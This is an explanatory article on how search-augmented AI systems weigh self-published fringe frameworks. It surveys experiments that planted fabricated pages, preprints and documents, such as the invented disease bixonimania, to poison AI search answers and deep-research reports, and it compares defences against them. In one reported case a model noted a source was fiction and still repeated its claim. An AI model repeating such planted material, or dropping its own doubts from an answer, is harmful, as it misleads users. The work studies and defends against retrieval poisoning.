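# How Retrieval-Using AI Systems Should Weigh Self-Referential Fringe Frameworks

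## Self-referential fringe frameworks and how AI search works

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves documents, usually from the web, and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT does this when it searches, and so do the "deep research" agents that search for many rounds before writing a long report. This can cause a problem when a theory exists almost entirely in texts by its own author, who coins the terms and cites their own earlier work, and nobody else has checked the claims. A search for such a theory can return a dozen papers with abstracts, reference lists and permanent identifiers, which a model can easily mistake for the literature of a small research field.

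### Three features

A self-referential fringe framework is a system of claims that lies far from accepted scholarship and draws its support almost entirely from documents by its author or adherents. The author invents names for the central entities or processes, and the claims are hard to state without them. A reference given for a doubtful step usually leads to another document in the same set. No independent source, meaning one whose author had no part in making or promoting the claims, has evaluated them.

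Martin Gardner, who published a survey of pseudoscience in 1952, held that "cranks work in almost total isolation from their colleagues" and noted that their jargon was full of terms they had coined themselves. Michael Shermer recounts this in Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002). Many of the other traits Gardner listed concern temperament, such as a conviction of genius or a sense of persecution. These are of little use to a retrieval system, which has access only to documents, and an author's personality is poor evidence about a claim anyway.

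A self-referential framework's lack of outside testing matters more than how carefully its author reasons. Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Tom Settle's 1971 argument that science differs from magic because criticism is built into its institutions, not because individual scientists are rational. On that view, a lone author may reason as carefully as any laboratory scientist, but the results aren't dependable unless other people check them for mistakes.

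Calling all this "pseudoscience" would claim too much. Under one definition that Hansson discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pseudoscientific claim is one that is not scientific and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Hansson warns that judging whether a claim is scientific can take specialised knowledge of the subject. The three features above describe a documentary record, so a program or a patient reader can check them without first settling the physics or the medicine.

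### What a framework is not

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions as a warning a journalist who recently made up a story, posted it on a personal website, and found within a day that well-known AI assistants were passing it on as true. The retrieval failure is much the same when an assistant repeats a fringe framework as fact, but the right answer is different. A hoaxer knows the claim is false, while a framework's author may believe every word of it, so calling the framework a fabrication would itself be false.

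A conspiracy theory is a claim of secret collusion, often defended with circular reasoning that treats evidence against the plot as evidence for it. A fringe framework about the structure of the proton doesn't have to involve a conspiracy, but some authors later allege one to explain why journals reject their papers, as Gardner observed. In those cases, the two categories overlap.

Hansson also distinguishes promoting a theory of one's own from science denial, which sets out to fight an established result. Self-referential fringe frameworks mostly belong with promotion. Unlike deniers, promoters seldom manufacture controversies with mainstream science, and advocates of astrology and homeopathy tend to describe their theories as compatible with it. A system that looks only for open conflict with a consensus will therefore probably detect a denialist page sooner than a self-contained framework.

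Mistaken mainstream papers are a separate case. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a biochemist whose experiment seems to show that a protein plays an essential role in muscle contraction, while her colleagues agree that the result is an artefact. A second biochemist runs one sloppy experiment after another and always reads them as support for a role that other scientists do not accept. The first case is bad science, but only the second counts as pseudoscience in ordinary usage, because it involves a sustained effort to promote a deviant doctrine. Colleagues have also examined the first result, so a search system has some chance of finding their correction.

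Self-referential fringe frameworks are hardest to distinguish from heterodox work, which departs from the prevailing view in its field but can be tested and may be right. No single criterion separates the two. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be able to conflict with some possible observation. Critics whom Hansson cites in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this rule excludes legitimate science and admits some pseudosciences. Astrology, for example, makes testable claims, which researchers have tested and refuted. Heterodox work can also show all three features in its early years, because the first papers on any new theory come from its author and often introduce new words. It loses the third feature when an outsider tests it.

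A claim that has not been validated may still be true. Gardner placed the expansion of the universe among hypotheses that were highly debatable for lack of data, and it is now about as secure as anything in cosmology. The example has limits, since many astronomers were working on expansion in the 1950s and nobody could have called it one person's private system. Still, an answer that calls an untested claim "debunked" wrongly implies that someone has refuted it.

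### The retrieval pipeline

A search-augmented model typically answers a question in six steps: query rewriting, retrieval, reranking, reading, synthesis and citation. Some systems merge or skip a few of them.

The first step is *query rewriting*. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically turns the user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that split the question into subgoals, then write several queries for each, guided by the evidence gathered so far. A coined term found in the first round of reading can thus become a search query in the second, and that query may be a data void, meaning one for which little or no reliable material exists. The system can already take trustworthiness into account at this step by adding queries for replications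 or criticism, or by asking about the same phenomenon in the field's ordinary terms.

*Retrieval* by similarity works on vectors. An embedding model converts the query and every document into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The score of a document d for a query q is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

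The system keeps the documents with the highest scores. The formula does not account for who wrote a document, who reviewed it, or whether its results held up. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic may get similar vectors, so the retriever cannot prefer the guideline. This is strictly true only of systems that rank by similarity alone. Commercial web search engines also use other signals, such as links between pages.

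*Reranking* reorders the candidates and shortens the list. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes a reranker that sits directly after the search call and selects which results the agent will read. This is a natural place to check sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon retrieve three times as many candidates as they need and multiply each similarity score by a reliability prior, a number assigned to a source based on its type before anyone reads its content. The prior is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources, and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

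On ten health queries over 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten queries. This is a weak result because every planted document carried a low-reliability label by design. Real labels are less dependable. Predatory journals, for example, charge authors fees and misrepresent how they review papers.

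The next stage is *reading*, when the selected text enters the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. The model can then examine the content together with authorship and references, provided the system has passed along more than a snippet. A separate program can do part of this assessment. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), an evaluator model gives each retrieved document a credibility score from 0 to 10, whereas the methods compared with it take the five most similar documents. The test resembles the problem of fringe frameworks because, for each question, the experimenters insert three different documents that support the same wrong answer.

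In *synthesis*, the model decides what to assert and how firmly. To decide how far to trust the documents as a group, it needs to know whether five texts that agree come from five investigators or from one. Zhang and colleagues say the writer's task is to select relevant evidence, organise it coherently, and ensure consistency and completeness. These criteria do not include independence, and a set of texts by one author can do well on all of them.

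In the last step, *citation*, the system attaches links to its statements. It can also check whether each source supports the sentence beside it, which establishes where a claim came from but not whether it is true. OpenAI advises users to open cited sources and to use an authoritative one when accuracy matters, which leaves much of the final checking to the reader.

The prose of an AI answer gives readers little help in judging its sources. Einarsson and colleagues tested an Icelandic public service on the European Union before its launch, with five social science students as expert reviewers. The reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%). Of their 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. Yet the answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the others in whether they addressed the question,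 stayed in scope or read well. They did score slightly lower on each measure, so a larger sample might find a modest difference, but it would hardly be large enough to warn a reader.

The same team also tried listing trusted domains in the prompt, but this raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to only 21%.

### Framework F and Framework G

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. Framework F consists of 40 documents by one author. Together they contain 600 references, 480 of them to the author's own documents. One outside paper mentions the framework in passing but does not test or use it.

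Framework G, also invented, has the same figures as F: 40 documents, one author, 600 references, 480 of them to the author's own work, and one outside citation. The paper citing G reports a measurement by an independent laboratory that confirmed a surprising prediction from the framework. The philosopher Imre Lakatos treated such confirmations as the mark of a progressive research programme, as opposed to one that only accommodates known facts. A single confirmation does not establish G, because the laboratory may have erred or a rival theory may predict the same value. But G has passed an outside test, so by the definition above it is heterodox work, and only F is a self-referential fringe framework.

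Suppose a user asks a similarity-based system about F or G by name, the index holds all 41 relevant documents, and the system passes five to the model. If it drew the five at random, they would include the outside paper about 12% of the time (5 in 41). Similarity ranking may well do worse than chance, because the author's texts use the framework's terms on every page and the outside paper may use them only once. In most runs, then, the model would receive only documents by the author, whether the user asked about F or G.

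A reliability prior can change which documents rank highest. If the author's documents have the "unknown" prior of 0.35 and a similarity of 0.90, each scores 0.315. A peer-reviewed outside paper with a similarity of only 0.50 scores 0.475 and ranks first, provided it reached the candidate pool. This happens for both F and G, because a prior based on source type is the same for a passing mention and a laboratory measurement. The model can tell the two frameworks apart only at the reading step, when it has the outside paper to read.

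A system can make two errors here. It can present F as established knowledge, leading a user to mistake one person's untested claims for the view of a field. It can also omit G or dismiss it along with F, so the user never learns that a laboratory confirmed one of G's predictions. If G is sound, this second error is a wrongful discount, which means giving work less credit than it deserves.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. The Icelandic test showed a similar tradeoff on a larger scale. When the system drew only on a curated archive of vetted articles, reviewers flagged a source in 6% of answers, always because it was out of date, but they judged that only 48.5% of the answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% for open web search. Such an archive would exclude F, and very likely G too. Any rule based on the figures F and G share involves the same tradeoff. A lenient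 rule would accept F as a literature, while a strict one would discard the laboratory's measurement along with everything else about G.

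## How an author's own terms fill the search results

On most subjects, a web search returns pages by people who disagree with one another, so a model that reads several of them has some chance of noticing a dispute. But if one person coined a term and nobody else uses it, a search for that term returns only that person's pages, which all agree.

### From a coined term to unanimous results

Suppose the person who wrote the 40 documents in the invented case, Framework F, calls the framework's central process "sorvic drag". The one outside paper does not use the phrase, so every page that contains it is the author's. A user comes across the phrase in a forum and asks a search-augmented model what it means. The system searches for "sorvic drag", finds only documents from those 40, and passes five of them to the model. All five define the term the same way and treat the process as real. The model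 then writes a clear definition with five citations.

Every step here works as intended, because the author's pages are the most relevant ones for that query, but the query is a data void. If the user had described the same phenomenon in the field's usual vocabulary, the 40 documents would have competed with everything other researchers have written about it, and most would probably not have reached the model.

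### Why missing rebuttals say little

Critics rarely write about obscure theories, so a careful system might search for criticism of sorvic drag, find none, and treat the theory as unchallenged. Refuting such a theory takes a specialist time, earns little credit, and gives it publicity. A critic who does write a refutation may use the field's standard terms, so a search for the coined phrase can miss it.

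A likelihood ratio shows how little the silence is worth. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

LR = P(no rebuttal | the theory is sound) / P(no rebuttal | the theory is unsound)

This example uses made-up percentages and assumes for simplicity that critics never rebut anything sound. If they rebut 90% of unsound claims about a famous drug, the ratio for an unrebutted claim is 1 / 0.10 = 10, which is real support. If they rebut only 2% of unsound theories that hardly anyone has heard of, the ratio is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. Any low rate of rebuttal gives a ratio close to 1, and at exactly 1 the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

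### Fifty-six voids with one page each

Coined terms are one of five sources of data voids that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd identified in a 2019 report on ordinary web search. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested all five on AI search. They drafted 90 short fabricated claims, kept the 56 that passed their checks, and published a 700- to 1,000-word page about each. Before publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to real concepts.

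Twenty-five days after publication, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and got 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of those answers, 144 used the page's content and linked to it, five used the content without a link, and seven only listed the link. Fifteen of the pages were on new sites that the team left search engines to find on their own, and none of these pages appeared in any answer. The other 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of the answers about their claims.

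The results that Guerra and colleagues print for individual voids add up as follows.

| Type of void | How it arises | Example from the study | Answers with the planted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reliable reports exist | Small aircraft at an air show are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| New terms | Someone coins a term and supplies the content for it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors are switched off | 33 of 99 (33%) |
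| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, given a new meaning | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Fragmented concepts | A second name leads searchers away from the main body of writing | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sources have not addressed a loaded question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19 of 99 (19%) |

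Coined terms were near the middle of the five types and did not differ significantly from the average in a regression that adjusts for the hosting site, the model and other conditions (odds ratio 1.19, p = 0.41). The study included only 11 coined terms, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Individual terms also varied a great deal: the page on the "Mandate Skew Index", a supposed measure of the gap between a party's votes and its power, appeared in seven of nine answers, while the page on an "Algorithmic Layoff Tax" appeared in two.

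Coined terms probably matter more for fringe frameworks than these rates suggest, because the voids they create last. Reporters fill a breaking-news void when they publish what they have found, but the void around a coined term lasts until someone else writes about it, which may never happen if the theory is obscure.

An author can also create a fragmented concept by renaming something the field has already studied. One of the planted pages called informed consent a "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol", and it appeared in six of nine answers. A user who asks about the new name may never learn of the large literature under the old one.

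An author's page seems more likely to turn up when a question contains more of the author's vocabulary. When the researchers added two characteristic phrases from each planted page to the neutral questions, the pages appeared more often, rising from 28.6% to 39.3% for ChatGPT, from 32.1% to 39.3% for Gemini, and from 32.1% to 37.5% for Sonar Pro. Each model's gain was only three to six answers out of 56, so the consistent direction is more informative than the sizes.

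Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page's content, 40 (26.8%) included a caveat, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, passed on invented material without warning. Sceptical questions drew caveats in 18 of 44 cases and neutral questions in 8 of 50. But the planted page appeared about as often for sceptical questions (28% of answers) as for neutral ones (31%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

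### Which sites AI search cites

A page can fill a void only if the search system draws on the site that hosts it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services, four English-language and six Chinese-language, and recorded 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The most cited domains differed between services. The top twenty received 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu's publishing platform supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations.

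Among each service's ten most cited domains, between six and ten let ordinary users publish, with an average of 8.2. Frequent citation of a domain is therefore no sign that anyone has vetted what appears there. Ordinary users may not have written the cited pages, however, since companies and newspapers post on the same platforms.

Liu and colleagues then invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed engineering method for spacecraft fuel tanks that had never appeared on the web, and published nine articles about it, each on a different platform. Within seven days, all of the ten services except DeepSeek and Qwen had cited at least one article. From the day each service first cited an article, 63% of the answers on the topic (129 of 205) cited at least one, and 32% repeated one of the invented details. These percentages leave out the days before the first citation and the two services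 that never cited the articles, so they overstate how often an average user would have seen such answers.

The same team planted articles about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a question many people had already discussed. Only three services cited the articles, and after the first citation just 3.5% of answers repeated an invented detail. This fits the idea that existing material crowds out new articles, though the two topics also differ in other ways.

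A replication planted three posts on each of ten more invented topics, and AI answers cited the posts or repeated invented details for nine of them. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated its details. One topic was an abstract concept called the "RSR mechanism", which resembles a fringe framework more than a shop or a toy does. Six services cited the posts about it, in 36% of all answers on that topic.

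The replication did not work for every topic or service. The tenth topic, an aroma storage box, got no citations, apparently because the services misread its name or rewrote it into something else, so the query never reached the void. DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics, so the outcome also depends on how each service selects its sources. When the team deleted its original articles after eleven days, some services kept citing them for at least four more days. A withdrawn paper could likewise keep appearing in answers.

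A separate test used real but little-visited travel destinations. Forty posts on a self-hosted website drew no citation within a week, whereas a single article on a frequently cited platform produced one. This doesn't show that a theorist's personal website is harmless, because other pages about those destinations already existed, so the queries were not true voids, and a week is short. Guerra and colleagues placed 20 of their pages on a domain more than six years old, which is closer to the situation of an author who has kept a website for years. Those pages appeared in 101 of 180 answers.

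### Bixonimania

The fullest account of a coined term passing from the web into chatbots and then into a journal concerns bixonimania, an invented disease. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made it up, describing it as a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they released two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it in the first half of 2024. The lead author was listed as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that translates as "lying loser".

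The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on 50 "made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But the most obvious jokes are in the methods and the funding statement. The abstract reports a control group and p-values, and a system that read only the abstract would have needed some knowledge of optics or dermatology to notice anything wrong.

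In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT gave users opinions on whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were responses to prompts that named bixonimania, and others were responses to questions about eyelid colour and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she started from symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies and bring up bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions. This fits the pattern of a data void, since there is a large medical literature on red eyelids and there was almost none on bixonimania.

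The dates suggest that little material was needed. The earliest answers, given in April 2024, probably rested mainly on the blog posts, because the first preprint appeared only late that month and the second on 6 May. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test with training data in mind, but live web search is a more likely explanation for those answers, since a few weeks is a short time for new text to reach a model through training.

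Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Until the retraction, a search could return what looked like independent support, although the article only repeated the name. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she does not report comparing their answers from before and after the article.

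According to Smithsonian magazine, chatbots could still suggest bixonimania in 2025. The preprint by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) stayed online for 23 months until the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The absence of a public rebuttal for most of that time was not evidence that the disease existed.

After the press reported the experiment in April 2026, several AI systems began to give corrected answers. Newer models may be better at spotting such fakes, but the search results had also changed, because the web now had news stories about the hoax, a Wikipedia article, and an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*. Bixonimania was no longer a data void, so the corrected answers are weak evidence of how the same systems would handle a coined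 term that no newspaper has covered.

### How a sincere author's documents differ

None of these experiments used work whose author believed it. The experimenters knew their claims were false, so they could count every unqualified appearance as a failure. Nobody can score answers about a real framework so simply. A good answer about the invented Framework G would cite both the author's documents and the laboratory's measurement. Guerra and colleagues doubt that a machine can reliably tell planted pages from niche or emerging views, and suggest that the judgement may need human oversight.

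Another difference is quantity, since neither team tested anything like 40 long documents that had accumulated over years. Guerra's team published one page for each claim and regards its results as a lower bound, because several pages could appear to corroborate one another. Liu's team came closer to a one-author corpus by posting between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented gadgets on a single platform. Citations across the ten services rose from 24 for the gadget with one article to 128 for the gadget with 20. The gadgets had different names and their articles went online at different times, so the number of articles may not explain the whole increase.

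The reference lists also differ. The preprint on bixonimania lists nine references, none of them to work by its supposed authors. Three of the titles name the disease, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team began circulating the word. Looking those papers up would have exposed the fraud, but counting self-citations would not have. The same two checks give opposite results for Framework F, whose 480 references to the author's own documents lead to texts that exist but make up 80% of the total.

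## How language models treat the sources they retrieve

Researchers have studied how language models treat retrieved documents by placing faulty ones among a model's sources and checking whether its answer repeats their errors.

### One false document in a research report

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep-research agents on 100 questions from an existing benchmark. For each question, a language model invented one false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. One question asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The documents for that question claim that a program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field use it. The researchers confirmed against authoritative records that all 100 conclusions were false, and kept 5,933 documents.

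They inserted some of these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and tested each agent with three language models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own answer. Mentioning the claim, attributing it to a source or expressing doubt about it did not count.

None of the reports adopted a false conclusion when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more had little further effect, with an average of 61.0% for three planted documents and 58.3% for five. Their rank in the search results also made almost no difference. Adoption was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

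Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted planted material in 40.5% of reports when it appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when it appeared only in the last search before writing. When it appeared early, later searches could still find better material. Likewise, an agent that looks up a coined term only late in its research has less time to find outside views.

The overall adoption rate combines how often an agent finds a planted document with how often its report then endorses the conclusion:

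adoption rate = P(agent retrieves a planted document) × P(report adopts the conclusion | agent retrieves one)

WebThinker running Intern-S1-Pro retrieved planted documents 72% of the time and endorsed them in 76.4% of those cases, for an overall rate of 55%. With Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved them 98% of the time and endorsed them in 51% of those cases, for an overall rate of 50%. Across the six combinations, the endorsement rate after retrieval ranged from 51% to 81%. That rate is the better guide for questions that name a coined term, because the agent is almost certain to retrieve the author's documents.

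### Paper format and publisher names

The same team varied the planted documents' format and supposed publishers. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| Format and publisher | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, prestigious institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, mid-ranking institution | 57.7% | 46% |
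| Paper, obscure publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog article, prestigious institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, prestigious institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Forum or social media post, prestigious institution | 37.5% | 28% |

Format mattered more than the publisher for the open-source agents. Changing a paper into a post lowered adoption of the false conclusion by 23.5 percentage points, while replacing a prestigious institution with an obscure publisher lowered it by 14.8. The publisher mattered more for Gemini, whose adoption rate fell by 46 points when the publisher changed and 26 when the format changed. Gemini also adopted the false conclusion more often when it had more documents, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers could not alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, which may explain some of these differences.

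Length may account for part of the format effect, since the longer formats also had higher adoption rates. The papers ran to 1,200–2,000 words, the blog articles to 700–1,100, the news articles to 450–800 and the posts to 120–300. A paper also has room for methods and detailed results. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) reports that some internal model features associated with research quality respond to descriptions of rigorous methods. Others respond to academic jargon, although their role is unclear.

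Of the papers in the table, those from obscure publishers, such as personal blogs and niche forums, are most like a self-published framework. Their text was as polished as that of the other papers. The gap between 46.2% and 8% in their row suggests that the choice of system could matter a great deal for Framework F.

### Why models repeat claims they can recognise as false

Before the experiment, five models with web access had classified every planted document as misleading. Three of them later ran the open-source agents and endorsed the documents' conclusions. But the unanimous result makes the models look more skilled than they were, because the researchers revised or discarded any document that even one of the five accepted.

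Judging a document is also easier than writing a report. Each verifier received one document and instructions to look up its central claim. The agents had a broad question, up to ten results from every search, and no instructions to check any particular claim.

The verifiers also had instructions to class a claim as misleading if they found no support for it in memory or through a web search. Under that rule, the first sound paper on a new idea would also count as misleading. Framework F would fail the test, and Framework G would pass only if the verifier found the laboratory's measurement.

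The ability to look things up probably explains part of the verifiers' success. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted.

But models also overlook faults visible in the text itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, which is more than 50 times too narrow.

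When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed this kind of claim in isolation, it identified the flaw every time. When it had to weigh all four sources and produce an estimate, it questioned the interval in its reasoning in only 15% of cases, and still endorsed the source in 65% of those. Across all models and topics, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods raised a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

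Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two of the models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. In Qwen 32B, the classifiers could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when a claim appeared alone, with an average score of 0.87 (0.5 is chance). With four sources present, the score fell to 0.52. The classifiers could still reliably detect whether a source described suitable methods, which is consistent with the influence of paper format in the agent experiment.

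Some errors occur simply because models don't recognize the flaw in a source. One set of fake statistics included a p-value lower than the study design could produce, and no model identified that flaw more than 23% of the time, even in isolation.

### Two defences and their cost

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first adds instructions to the user's question, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supports it, and not to count sources that merely repeat the same unsupported claim. The second gives the finished report to a reviewing agent, which looks up each important claim and keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes it.

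| Defence | Adoption across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions | 37–57% |
| Reviewing agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the defences worked best for two of the models. But with Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both defences together, compared with 57% with the instructions alone and 58% with the reviewing agent alone. The reviewer searched the same pool as the original agent, so it could retrieve the planted documents again and accept them as support. A reviewer that checked a claim from Framework F by searching for the framework's coined terms would have the same problem.

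These figures count only false conclusions, so a defence would score perfectly if it made an agent reject every unusual finding, including the laboratory's measurement for Framework G. Pradhan and Goley did measure how warnings affect the use of sound evidence, and concluded that instructions to check sources produce blanket scepticism. They scored reliance on a source that disagrees with the others from 0, when the model's estimate follows the other sources, to 1, when it follows the disagreeing one. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the statistics for consistency lowered its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.15, but it also lowered its reliance on valid ones by 0.17, a wrongful discount.

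Their results for Opus 4.5 are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. The same instruction cut its reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was similarly selective when it had a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, but writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaws in advance.

### When the dubious source is the only one

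In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) compared how models behaved with and without a better source. Their documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, each with a matching web address. In every prompt, they told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

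The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give different figures. In the third, the model has to write a factual summary based on a reliable document and an unreliable one that contain different facts. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction and any reliable source was Britannica.

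| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | The two sources conflict | Summary of both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always followed Britannica when the two disagreed, but it almost always repeated the fan fiction when no other source answered the question. It could evidently rank the sources but seldom declined to answer. A search for a coined term likewise turns up no competing source. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may decline more often.

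A language model can identify a problem with a source in its reasoning, then leave the warning out of its answer. While preparing one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a document was fan fiction and needed corroboration, then found none. It still wrote in the summary that an agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

Commercial assistants do better on claims that fact-checkers have already covered. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, put 100 such claims to four assistants with web search switched on. They phrased each claim six ways, some as a fact-checker would and others as a believer would.

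Credible sources made up 86.3% of rated citations for Perplexity, 80.0% for Qwen Chat, 75.2% for GPT-4o and 71.4% for GPT-5. Sources with low credibility ratings made up between 0.7% and 2.3%. GPT-4o cited low-credibility sources slightly more often when answering believers' questions (2.7% against 1.8%), but the margins of error overlap.

When Qwen Chat cited at least one low-credibility source, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sources. GPT-5 cited credible sources more often in its slower "thinking" mode (85.8% against 69.8%). However, it switched to that mode in only 58 of 600 conversations, and the switch was automatic, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

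The low rates of bad citations probably would not extend to a framework that nobody has reviewed. About 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site, and no such site covers Framework F. Vykopal and colleagues also excluded unrated domains from their percentages and counted research publications as credible, so a paper from Framework F could have been left out of the score or have improved it.

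### Built-in preferences and labels

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines how the source of information affects whether language models favour it. According to the paper, an earlier study by Wan and colleagues (2024) looked at the relevance and style of evidence, but not at who supplied it. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from different sources about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

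This order reversed when a table of facts from one social media user appeared twice. All 13 models then preferred it to a single table from a government agency. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, nearly as large as the 34 points when two different users each supplied the same table. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points. The models thus responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people named as its source.

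This seems to conflict with the agent experiment, where extra documents added little. One possible reason is that Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two rival answers without reasoning first. The agents' sources may seldom have disputed the invented claims directly, so one document was often enough. Repetition may matter more when the model also sees a source that contradicts the claim.

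Models also favour some academic publishers over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of research articles with equivalent content but different journal or conference names. The models chose the article attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but 19% of the time for computer vision. They also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure based on recent citations.

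Models' stated preferences often differed from their choices, so a developer can't tell how a system will treat a self-published paper just by asking it which publishers it trusts. In a separate test with news articles, telling models not to favour any source had little effect.

None of these experiments tested the effect of changing only a text's label from "preprint" to "peer-reviewed", but other labels do have some influence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim attributed to an apparently credible outside source changes models' answers far more often than the same claim stated as the user's belief.

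A warning label may do little good by itself. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 5 adopted a false record in 15 of 24 trials when metadata marked it "unchecked", and in 14 of 24 without the metadata. With the metadata, the model also used correct records less often (3 of 12 trials, against 11 of 12 without it). In a separate run where the model had a tool for checking records, it adopted no false records in 96 trials.

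### Forty papers by one author

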